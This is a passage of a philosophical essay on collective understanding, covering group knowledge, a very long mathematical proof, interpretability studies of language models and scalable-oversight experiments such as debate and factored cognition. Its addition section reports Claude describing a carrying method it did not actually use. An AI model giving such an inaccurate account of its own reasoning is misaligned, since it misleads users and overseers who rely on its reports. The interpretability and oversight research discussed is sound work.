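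Boyd argues that a group's understanding can depend on more than how many of its members understand. The philosopher Sven Delarivière defends collective understanding by starting from what it takes to credit anyone with understanding, which he ties to what they can do. If a group can explain a topic, answer questions about it and deal with new cases because of how its members work together, it has the abilities that we accept as evidence of understanding in a person. This argument applies the account of understanding as a cluster of abilities to a group.

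Alexander Bird has developed the corresponding view of knowledge. He imagines a scientist, Dr N., who publishes a discovery in a little-read journal. Years later Dr N. has died, and everyone else who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Then Professor O. finds it through an index and uses it. Bird thinks science knew the result even in the years when no living person did. He argues that science is a social knower because it produces statements, uses procedures such as peer review to make them likely to be true, and draws on them in further research and action.

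Bird's conditions are stricter than the instruction to the Boston jury, because what a single employee knows isn't yet a product of the bank and needn't influence anything the bank does. Jennifer Lackey has objected that even Bird's view separates knowledge too far from action. While nobody remembered Dr N.'s paper, nobody could act on it, and it is odd to say that a community knows a remedy that none of its doctors could prescribe. Bird can answer that the paper was available to anyone who searched. That may be enough for knowledge, but it doesn't seem enough for understanding, because a paper can't answer a question that its author didn't foresee.

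Individualists, who credit only individuals with understanding, can point out that whenever a group answers a question, some person writes the answer. They can also explain group knowledge easily. In 1985, John Hardwig discussed a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done or vouched for all the work. One possibility he offered was that each author could still know the result by trusting the others. But trust helps less with understanding, as in Pritchard's example of the tides. If no physicist grasps how all the parts of the experiment support its result, individualists have to say that nobody fully understands the result, although everyone involved may know that it is true.

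### A proof spread over 500 papers

Mathematics has a much larger example. A mathematical group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections that leave a square looking the same. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, roughly as whole numbers are built from primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about $8 \times 10^{53}$ elements.

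The usual estimate is that the original proof takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in about 500 articles by about 100 authors, with most of the articles published between 1955 and 2004. It works by contradiction. Suppose the list is incomplete, and let $G$ be the smallest finite simple group missing from it. Any smaller simple group is on the list, so mathematicians can use what they know about the listed groups to study the parts of $G$ and show that $G$ must be one of the listed groups after all. Since $G$ might be put together in many ways, they divided the possibilities into cases and worked on them separately.

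The authors therefore depended on one another for facts about the listed groups, and their cases together had to cover every possible $G$. If the cases missed one, the theorem would remain unproved even if every article was correct. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme for finishing the work, so that specialists could see where their results belonged.

In 1983 Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete, but it still lacked the case of the quasithin groups. Geoffrey Mason's manuscript on that case, about 800 pages long, was unfinished and unpublished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually proved the case in two volumes with more than 1,200 pages, published in 2004. Aschbacher wrote that year that, for the moment, the classification could be regarded as a theorem.

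His caution was justified. One argument had used the wrong value for the Schur multiplier of an exceptional group called $M_{22}$. This number limits how the group can be extended. Two mathematicians had published it as 3 and then corrected it to 6, but Pierre Mazet showed in 1979 that it is 12. Because of the mistake, the proof had left out a case, which Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon supplied only in 2008. For almost three decades, the literature contained both the right value and an argument that had gone wrong because of the earlier ones. Mathematicians had distributed knowledge of the gap, just as the three bank employees had distributed knowledge that a report was due.

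The deflationary account seems too harsh here. It implies that the community as a whole didn't understand this proof, because most of the 100 authors specialized in a few of its parts. But someone who asked why there couldn't be a 27th exception could get an answer from the community, with reasons for every step, by going from one specialist to another. No individual could have given the full answer from memory.

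An individualist can reply that Gorenstein and Aschbacher understood the plan of the proof, much as the officer on the bridge understands how the bearings depend on one another without taking them himself. They could say which results would fail if a particular case were wrong, while others understood the details of individual cases. This describes the mathematicians accurately, and for many purposes it is enough. But on this account nobody understands the full explanation of the theorem, even though people can obtain, question and repair it.

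The account in terms of organised abilities handles this better. On this account, the community understands the proof to the extent that its members can bring the parts together when a question requires it, so the two gaps count against the community's understanding and not just one author's. The correct value for $M_{22}$ was available to everyone, but it didn't change the argument that depended on it, so the work was poorly integrated there. The eventual repairs count in the community's favour. Aschbacher thought that a proof this long almost certainly contained errors, but that each one could almost certainly be corrected easily. If he is right, the ability to repair the proof is better evidence of understanding than the absence of mistakes.

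That ability depends on living people. Gorenstein, Solomon and Richard Lyons began a second proof, expected to run to about 5,000 pages, partly because the specialists who knew the first one well were growing old. Gorenstein died in 1992, and ten volumes had appeared by 2023. Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon published an outline of the original proof in 2011. If all the specialists died before anyone had learned from them, every page would still be in the library, and Bird could say that mathematics still knew the theorem. But nobody could explain why a particular case was needed, or fix it if it failed, until someone had read enough of the proof to work out again how its parts fit together.

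## A language model that adds two numbers

The parts of a large language model can't explain what they do, unlike the specialists who classified the finite simple groups, who could each explain their own part of the proof. Each part of the model is a small piece of arithmetic that nobody designed individually, and researchers have to find out what it does by observing the numbers and altering them. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the model Claude, researchers at Anthropic write that they "don't understand how models do most of the things they do". But researchers have traced a few simple tasks, including adding two numbers, closely enough to see how the parts combine.

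### How the layers share their results

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It first turns each word of the text into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a series of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers. Each layer works in two steps.

1. Its attention heads read the lists for the current word and the words before it, and add some of what they find to the current word's list. Each head selects different information.
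2. A block of simple units, called neurons, then combines what is now in the list and adds its own results.

The heads and neurons add to the list and don't replace it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write this, with some details left out, as

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{MLP}}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

Here $x_i$ is the list that enters layer $i$, $\Delta_h$ is what head $h$ adds, and $\Delta_{\text{MLP}}$ is what the neurons add once the heads have changed the list to $x_i^{\text{mid}}$. After the last layer, the model turns the final word's list into probabilities for the next word. Researchers call the changing list the residual stream. A result from layer 3 is still in the list at layer 10 unless some part has cancelled it, so later parts can use it. Fodor's encapsulated modules had no shared list through which they could use each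 other's results.

We can picture a list of numbers as a point in a space with many dimensions. Moving the point in a particular direction can mean that more of a certain thing is present, and researchers call such a direction a feature. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature therefore affects what the model writes, rather than only being active when the bridge comes up.

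Queloz and Beckmann designed their relay jury to resemble this arrangement. Each morning's panel stands for a layer, and the notes on the table stand for the features in the residual stream. Jurors who pick out notes stand for attention heads, jurors who process them stand for neurons, and the verdict stands for the next word. Queloz and Beckmann call a system like this, with nobody in charge, "polyphonic", a word from Mikhail Bakhtin's account of the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels. They mean that its outputs come from many mechanisms of uneven quality, which can complement, duplicate or drown out one another.

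### 36 plus 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to reproduce Claude's calculations with units, called features, that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret. They then worked out how much each active feature contributed to later ones and drew a diagram of the routes from question to answer. The diagram is only approximate, so they tested such diagrams by changing features in Claude itself.

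Claude adds 36 and 59 using separate pathways rather than the method children learn at school. One pathway combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produces a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and produces a sum that ends in 5. Claude has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have.

Neither pathway could give the answer by itself, since 92 is wrong and many numbers end in 5. But 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92. In general, numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the correct last digit and an estimate that is off by less than five leave only one possible sum.

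Claude could have memorised the answer to 36 + 59, so getting it right is weak evidence that it did anything more. The researchers found stronger evidence in texts that contain no sums, where the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active. One of these texts was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helped Claude to predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two 9s, whose sum ends in 8, the prediction changed to 1998. The same small part evidently does the same addition in very different texts.

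When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. That method works, but the analysis showed that Claude had used the other one. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, but learned to add because adding improved its predictions. Claude's explanation resembles the one the split-brain patient gave for the shovel, because the process that produced the answer played no part in producing the explanation.

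Queloz and Beckmann say that Claude can both add and explain how to add, but that the two abilities aren't integrated. That seems fair. Many people who are quick at mental arithmetic would also describe the school method if asked. Claude's explanation is evidence that it can describe addition correctly, not of how it arrived at 95.

### One adder for numbers, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how another model, Llama-3.1-8B, answers questions such as what month is six months after August. The model represents the months as points on a circle, so it could have found the answer by moving six places round it. Small networks that researchers trained only on this kind of arithmetic do something similar. One of them at first seemed only to memorise its examples. According to Queloz and Beckmann, a researcher left it training during a holiday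 and came back to find that it could solve problems it hadn't been trained on and had become simpler inside.

To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February in its later layers, rather than going round the circle of months. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving part of the model's internal state from one problem to another. When they put the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, whatever the question had been. When they put the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never the name of a month.

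Most of the adding takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. Silencing these 28 reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while silencing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

The 28 neurons form groups, and each group represents the sum $n$ as an angle on a circle with a certain period $T$:

$$\theta_T = \frac{2\pi n}{T}.$$

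The angle depends only on the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$, so most groups leave several possible answers. For a sum of 14, they leave these:

| Period of the circle | Remainder | Sums from 1 to 20 that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | every even number |
| 5 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19 |
| 10 | 4 | 4, 14 |
| 20 | 14 | 14 |

The other circles are useful alongside the one with a period of 20 because neighbouring numbers lie close together on a large circle and are easy to confuse. On a circle of 100, 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart, while on a circle of 2 they are on opposite sides. When the researchers silenced only the two neurons that separate odd from even sums, the model gave more probability to neighbouring wrong answers.

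This is good evidence that Llama has a general method of addition, because it uses the same few neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Its answers about months are less impressive. When the number of months to add was no more than 12, it answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly, and most of its mistakes came when the answer fell in the following year. Even then, it often got the sum right. One question it answered wrongly was about twenty months after October, for which the sum is 30. When the researchers moved the internal state into an ordinary addition problem, they found the correct sum in 63 per cent of their attempts. The model also failed at explicit problems about remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24. So it can add well and still have a poor grasp of why 14 means February, and the researchers haven't yet analysed how it gets from the sum to the month.

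### Is there only one circuit for each task?

Queloz and Beckmann describe a localisation fallacy, in which someone finds a mechanism that is sufficient for a task and then assumes that nothing else in the model could do the task properly. Someone would commit this fallacy if they concluded that Llama was only guessing on a question about months because the 28 neurons were inactive.

Their main evidence against the assumption comes from Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 for circuits, small sets of connections between its parts that can do a task with every other connection switched off. One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 gets this right if it makes "Mary" more probable than "John", so guessing would score 50 per cent. They searched twice, and the second search penalised any connection the first had used. The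 searches found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500. Both circuits scored 100 per cent, and they shared only 96 connections.

They then ran the search twenty times for each task, with the penalty and without it. The results for the sentences about names were:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average connections in a circuit | 987 | 928.5 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
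| Connections that appeared in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Connections that appeared in all twenty | 20 | 11 |

The other tasks gave similar results. Someone who had run only one of these searches might have wrongly claimed to have found the only circuit for the task.

The circuits are less independent than they seem from these numbers, though. Two random sets as large as the first pair would share about 46 connections (1,158 × 1,289 ÷ 32,500), and twenty random sets would almost certainly share none. The 11 connections that the penalised searches shared score over 90 per cent by themselves, and three of them score 86.7 per cent. Chen and colleagues point out that none of the three is indispensable, because GPT-2 still scores at least 99.8 per cent with any one of them removed. But it scores only about 31 per cent with any two removed. Searches that excluded all three found no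 good circuit for the whole task. They succeeded only after the researchers divided the sentences into those that mention the giver first and those that mention the giver second.

It's also unclear whether GPT-2 normally uses all these circuits. When the researchers switched off the first set of 1,158 connections, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, even though the second set was still running, apart from the 96 connections the two sets share. This isn't surprising, because the search looked for sets whose removal would spoil the task, but it counts against the idea that one whole circuit takes over when another fails. Queloz and Beckmann have better evidence of one part taking over for another on a smaller scale, since other attention heads in GPT-2 compensate when someone suppresses a single head. Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are all active during normal operation. But a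 circuit that works when everything else is switched off may be one that GPT-2 could use for the task without normally doing so.

Even so, the localisation fallacy is a mistake. To avoid it, we only have to accept that a mechanism can be sufficient without being the only one.

### When shortcuts add up to a method

If a teacher discovers that a pupil solves word problems by adding whenever he sees "more" and subtracting whenever he sees "less", she will rightly doubt that he understands them. Queloz and Beckmann warn against doubting a model's understanding whenever it uses a crude shortcut, and call this mistake the heuristic exclusion fallacy. The pathway Claude uses to estimate "about 92" is a crude shortcut, but it is half of an exact method. Someone who examined only that pathway would underrate Claude's ability to add.

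Other shortcuts have nothing to correct them. In one experiment that Queloz and Beckmann describe, researchers trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were favourable. It did so reliably, but relied partly on actors' names, because some had appeared mostly in favourable reviews and others mostly in unfavourable ones. When the researchers swapped a name for one with the opposite associations, the verdict often changed. So even when several shortcuts agree, we have to find out whether other pathways make up for what each one misses. One way is to change a detail that shouldn't matter.

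### Good logic that loses the vote

A model may also contain a good method that doesn't determine its answer. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how models complete syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises with a term in common. They found evidence of a mechanism that repeats the first premise, then suppresses the term both premises share, and finally moves the correct term to the output.

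An argument's subject matter can interfere with this. Queloz and Beckmann give two valid examples. In the first, all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits. In the second, all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. The model is less likely to accept the second, because mechanisms that respond to the statements' plausibility outweigh the one that responds to their logical form.

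Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, measured effects of this kind with about 16,000 syllogisms, varying validity and plausibility independently. A model that relied only on logical form would do equally well on the plausible and the implausible ones. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both humans and the models of that time judged syllogisms more accurately when the content supported the logic. According to *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models still frequently favour what sounds plausible over what follows logically. Its remedy is to train small additional networks that push the model's internal state for a sentence like "All flowers need water" towards its state for "All X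 need Y".

Interventions like this can show whether a model already had the ability it seemed to lack. In an experiment on balancing parentheses, researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms already in the models, and accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. The models had failed even though they already had a good method. But because that method didn't determine their answers, it didn't help users who saw only the answers.

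### Queloz and Beckmann's definition

Queloz and Beckmann therefore define a model as understanding what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry". This means features, connections and circuits that match how things depend on one another in the subject closely enough to give correct answers reliably over some range of cases. The model has to contain this circuitry, activate it in that case and apply it correctly, and the circuitry has to control what the model writes. Sound circuitry can combine pathways that would each be inadequate alone, and different cases can use different circuitry.

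The requirement that the circuitry be applied correctly comes from work on a model that other researchers trained to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. The model nearly always produced legal turns, but its mistakes implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did badly when the researchers forced it to take detours. They concluded that it had no true map of the city. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the model's internal state. They traced the mistakes to a weak signal for the taxi's position on long or diverted trips. If they are right, the model had an accurate map but did not always apply it correctly.

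On this account, a model's understanding depends on how accurate and general its circuitry is and on how reliably that circuitry controls the output. The distinction is useful in practice because a model with no good method needs to learn one, while a model whose good method is outweighed by other methods needs better coordination among them. Both models may make the same mistakes, so telling them apart requires inspecting their internal workings.

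The definition is less convincing as an account of understanding in general. A pocket calculator has sound circuitry for addition, and every sum activates that circuitry, which controls the display. By this definition, the calculator seems to understand addition too. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that they want to know when to trust an output, and that we do trust calculators. But then they have defined well-founded competence, which a system can have without being able to give explanations or answer what-if questions, as understanding requires.

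### Fractured or sham understanding?

Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet his definition of understanding, but he calls their understanding fractured. Their internal variables tend not to match the natural variables of the subject, and their skill is spread over many fragments that each work locally instead of coming from a few reusable principles. This would explain why a system can outperform people on a hard task and then fail at one people find easy.

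Llama's adder fits this description only partly, since it reuses one mechanism for four kinds of question. But Freeborn proposed his hypothesis for neural networks in general. He says that language models need separate treatment, starting with whether they understand human language and only then turning to whether that gives them an understanding of the world. Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that the system has lost a unity it once had. They disagree with Freeborn mostly about the standard of comparison. Freeborn compares these systems with an ideal of scientific understanding, in which a few principles explain many facts. For Queloz and Beckmann, a collection of mechanisms can be enough if it reliably gives correct answers for the right reasons.

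In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and her colleagues reached a harsher conclusion. They asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme was, and it correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then had it complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", and it ended the third line with "soft". Asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said no. The researchers call this "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

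Queloz and Beckmann reply that there was something behind the façade, because GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise the mistake. They add that its answers can't show whether the right circuitry was missing, inactive, wrongly applied or overridden by other circuitry. That is true, but for the same reason the answers don't show that GPT-4o had any circuitry for composing rhymes. They do show poor integration, because the model could tell that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, but this didn't affect which word it chose.

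### Should anyone use the word?

Some critics think we shouldn't say that language models understand anything. Emily Bender and her colleagues called the models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and others prefer to say that they multiply matrices or match patterns. Searle's argument that handling symbols isn't enough for meaning leads to a similar conclusion. The critics can point out that a mathematical description of a model leaves nothing out. They can also say that the word "understand" encourages people to expect abilities to go together as they do in humans, for example that a model that can explain something can also do it. The rhyme example shows how badly wrong that expectation can be.

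Queloz and Beckmann answer that the mathematical description fits a good diagnosis and a ludicrous one equally well, so it doesn't help a doctor decide which to trust. They illustrate this with another of Anthropic's analyses. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs on the right, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances. It reached this answer through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the question hadn't named, rather than directly from words that often occur together. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's first suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented as possible diagnoses.

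Both routes would be pattern-matching, but a doctor has more reason to trust the one that goes through the disease. To distinguish them, a critic has to ask whether the model's patterns follow the causes of illness. Queloz and Beckmann say that in asking this, she has brought back the concept of understanding under another name.

They have shown that we need the distinction, which is an effective reply to people who think it doesn't matter how a model gets its answers, but a weaker one to someone who accepts the distinction and dislikes the word "understanding". She can say that Claude's answer depended on an internal representation of the disease without suggesting that Claude could also treat the patient or that it experiences anything. Whichever word we use, we should say which ability we mean, what range of cases it covers, and what the evidence is.

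### Small models and large ones

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by today's standards. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 for their main results because it was the only model that all the earlier search methods supported. Feucht and colleagues warn that we can't assume other models have Llama's adder. The taxi model and the film-review classifier were each trained for one task. A mistake GPT-4o made with a rhyme is weak evidence about its successors. Nobody has traced everything done by a model as large as the ones people now use.

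Queloz and Beckmann treat the results from small models as proof that such mechanisms are possible. They also give reasons to think that larger models are better at forming them. For example, a small model may learn to handle common kinds of problem at the expense of a rare one, while a larger model has room to learn a proper method for both. But a larger model also has more mechanisms that could interfere with one another, and it may not use a good method even when it has one.

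Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more room to combine what their parts can do. The model rereads this text at every later step, much as the navigation team reads its log. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 study by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues of a model trained to reason in this way. Its written reasoning consisted of a small number of moves, such as planning, checking and going back. Before that training, the model already had the patterns of internal activity for these moves, but it was bad at choosing when to use them. The researchers closed most of the gap between the two versions by adding a simple program that chose the earlier version's next move and nudged its internal state accordingly.

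## A problem divided among workers who each see a small piece

A model can write out more reasoning than anyone has time to check, and the person who asked may not know enough about the subject to check it. Some AI researchers therefore want to divide the work into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program. One AI system writes the change and a second looks for mistakes. The second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first defends the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, where the code relies on a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. A human judge can look up the version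 and decide which system is right.

The judge in this example has understood only one claim about a library, not the program. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debates of this kind, the AI researcher Sam Bowman says he hopes that any system's answer that people rely on will rest on something a human fully understood. That could mean that someone understood each step, which is easier to achieve than having one person understand how all the steps fit together.

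### A tree of copies

Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, proposed an idealised way of dividing questions. In it, you have ten minutes to answer a hard question, but you can ask copies of yourself sub-questions. Each copy also has ten minutes and can ask further copies sub-questions of its own. If everyone asks ten sub-questions and the tree has six levels below you, there are a million copies at the bottom. Together they do about 19 years of work, though none works for more than ten minutes.

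Nobody can copy people, so Christiano's plan is to train models to imitate them. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, explained the steps on the podcast AXRP (2021). You first train a model to imitate you doing small tasks. You then answer bigger questions by passing parts of them to this model, and train a second model to imitate the two of you working together. The second model does the work of a two-level tree, and repeating the process should produce one model that does the work of a very large tree. The Future of Life Institute's grant description *Factored Cognition* calls the person with such helpers a resourceful but slow overseer.

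The scheme depends on what its supporters call the factored cognition hypothesis. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, describe it loosely as the idea that people can solve complex problems by dividing them repeatedly into easier, self-contained ones. A sub-problem is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing what the larger problem is. For example, someone working on part of a physics problem need not know that it has anything to do with physics. The most ambitious form of the hypothesis is that a large enough tree can answer any question this way.

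This approach depends on the systems reply holding in practice, since the whole tree is supposed to answer questions that no copy in it could answer or even follow. Unlike the man in Searle's room, each copy understands the messages it receives, so nobody has to explain how the messages get their meaning. The doubt is whether a subject that takes years to learn can be divided into questions that each take ten minutes. A demanding test would be to have people solve the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them had read.

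### Ten minutes on a program

The research organisation Ought built two web apps to test the idea on people, and describes them in a progress report (Ought, 2018). Mosaic had participants work through a tree of questions and sub-questions, while Relay let them divide the work in any way they liked.

Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in Relay between September and November 2018. One puzzle was to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed both to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

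The teams spent 48 hours in total, or about 72 minutes per problem. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so the teams had a reasonable amount of time on average. But the work was spread unevenly, and 15 of the problems never had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than individuals.

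The players' difficulties are more informative than the score. One player recalled getting ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a definite task, such as writing a fast test of whether a number is prime, which required no knowledge of the larger problem.

The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on one problem, but a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. To find a mistake like that, a programmer often has to understand both the problem and how the code is meant to solve it, and ten minutes wasn't enough for both. The sailors on the *Palau* caught one another's errors partly because they had done one another's jobs.

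Relay was still a weak test of Christiano's scheme. Each copy in that scheme would get a clear question, while Relay's players often got a confusing document and had to work out what to do with it.

### Judging a film review one step at a time

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument when none of them saw all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against these steps. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be right.

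Ought used an aggregation rule to combine several verdicts into one, accepting a claim only if every step in its argument passed. At least four people judged each step, and Ought collected 2,722 judgements in all. The table compares full arguments with simpler versions in which judges saw only the claim, or the claim and some quotations.

| | Claim only | Claim and quotations | Claim, sub-claims and quotations |
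|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Claims classified correctly | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The full arguments led to few false acceptances, but Ought chose the thresholds for passing a step after seeing the results. With other thresholds, only 55 per cent of the classifications were correct, which is little better than guessing. Ought also says it found no significant difference between the last two columns.

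Some of the mistakes came from dividing the text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", but meant immature people in their twenties. Remarks elsewhere in the review made this clear, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college, but they were hard to fit into a short quotation.

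Another review described a woman's bad day. She deals with an old racist at work, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and meets a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her new book. A reader can tell little about the film's quality from any single sentence, but the sentences together make the paragraph favourable.

Ought expected larger trees to handle cases like this better. A judge could work with a sub-claim such as "the reviewer describes these scenes with sympathy", but someone has to read the whole paragraph to come up with it. In this experiment, the experts who built the arguments had read the entire review, so the judges only had to check parts of an understanding that the experts already had.

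### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied the method to whole novels. Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. People trained it by writing example summaries and comparing the model's attempts. They could do this quickly without having read the books, because they could read the model's earlier summaries instead.

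The final summaries were sensible, but they were as good as summaries written by people for only about 5 per cent of books. Another model that saw only these summaries did competitively on a test of questions about books and film scripts. This was an early success in dividing up a task that takes a person many hours.

The method has trouble with details that become important later. Suppose a guest in the third chapter of a detective novel refuses sugar in her tea, and in the thirtieth the detective realises that she knew the sugar was poisoned. Someone summarising the third chapter alone would probably leave out the sugar, and nobody working only from the summary could recover it. In Christiano's scheme, a copy can ask whether anyone refused sugar, but it first has to suspect that the detail matters.

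### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a much larger division of labour, in which a language model solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle starts with all the disks on the first of three pegs, in order of size. The player has to move them to the third peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Earlier in 2025, other researchers had found that leading models usually succeeded with five or six disks and failed completely with more.

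Meyerson and colleagues used a fairly small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and made a separate request for every move. In each request, they gave the model the rules, the previous move and the current position, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. They repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed that answer to the next step.

Voting makes an enormous difference over so many moves. Let $p$ be the chance that a single answer is right, $k$ the lead an answer needs, and $s$ the number of moves. If mistakes are independent and, in the worst case, all wrong answers agree, the chance of solving the whole puzzle is

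$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, accepting the first answer each time gives practically no chance of success. Waiting until one answer is two votes ahead raises the chance to about 35 per cent, and waiting for a lead of three raises it to about 99.9 per cent.

Mistakes are not always independent, so Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these flaws were often signs of confusion. One move still needed 18 votes to settle. Two of the wrong answers came from reading the bottom disk on a peg as the top one. If most answers had contained the same misreading, the wrong move would have won the vote.

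### Where was the understanding of the puzzle?

The model didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Every request included a strategy with two rules:

1. If the previous move didn't move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
2. If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

A person could follow these rules without ever knowing why they work. They work because 20 disks can be moved to the third peg by moving the top 19 to the middle peg, moving the largest disk to the third, and then moving the 19 on top of it. Moving 19 disks can be divided in the same way, and so on down to a single disk.

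Someone who understands this can also say what would happen with a different number of disks. With 19, the same two rules would build the tower on the middle peg, the wrong one, even if every request produced the move the rules required and every vote was unanimous. Voting protects against errors in following the strategy, but it can't correct a strategy that is wrong for the number of disks.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and they set out to test execution. They also say that language models often suggest the strategy used in the experiment when nobody supplies one, so the model may have had some of the relevant knowledge, but the experiment didn't require it. Whoever worked out the strategy had the understanding that made dividing the problem work, and the million requests added competence in carrying it out.

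The puzzle is also unusually easy to pass from one worker to the next. To make the next move, a worker needs only the strategy, the last move and the positions of the 20 disks. A programmer in Relay, by contrast, might need to know what earlier players had tried and why it had failed.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model choose the divisions itself. In response to some requests, it proposed two easier problems to replace a multiplication and a way to combine their results. In response to others, it voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems that multiplied two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those that multiplied two six-digit numbers. This comes closer to Christiano's scheme, although people have known good ways to divide multiplication for centuries.

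Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether all important problems can be divided this way. They point out that everything a language model does already divides into elementary operations on a chip. They hope that most problems can also be divided into steps larger than those operations that people can still express in words. The human brain also shows that small steps can add up to understanding, but nobody could check a person's reasoning by reading the messages between her neurons.

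### When nobody can find the false step

The main objection to dividing questions is that some insights require one mind to hold many facts at once. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) gave a version of this objection based on expertise. An expert can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident of an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts think with concepts that laypeople don't have, and may trust those concepts because of long experience, not because of an argument from simpler principles.

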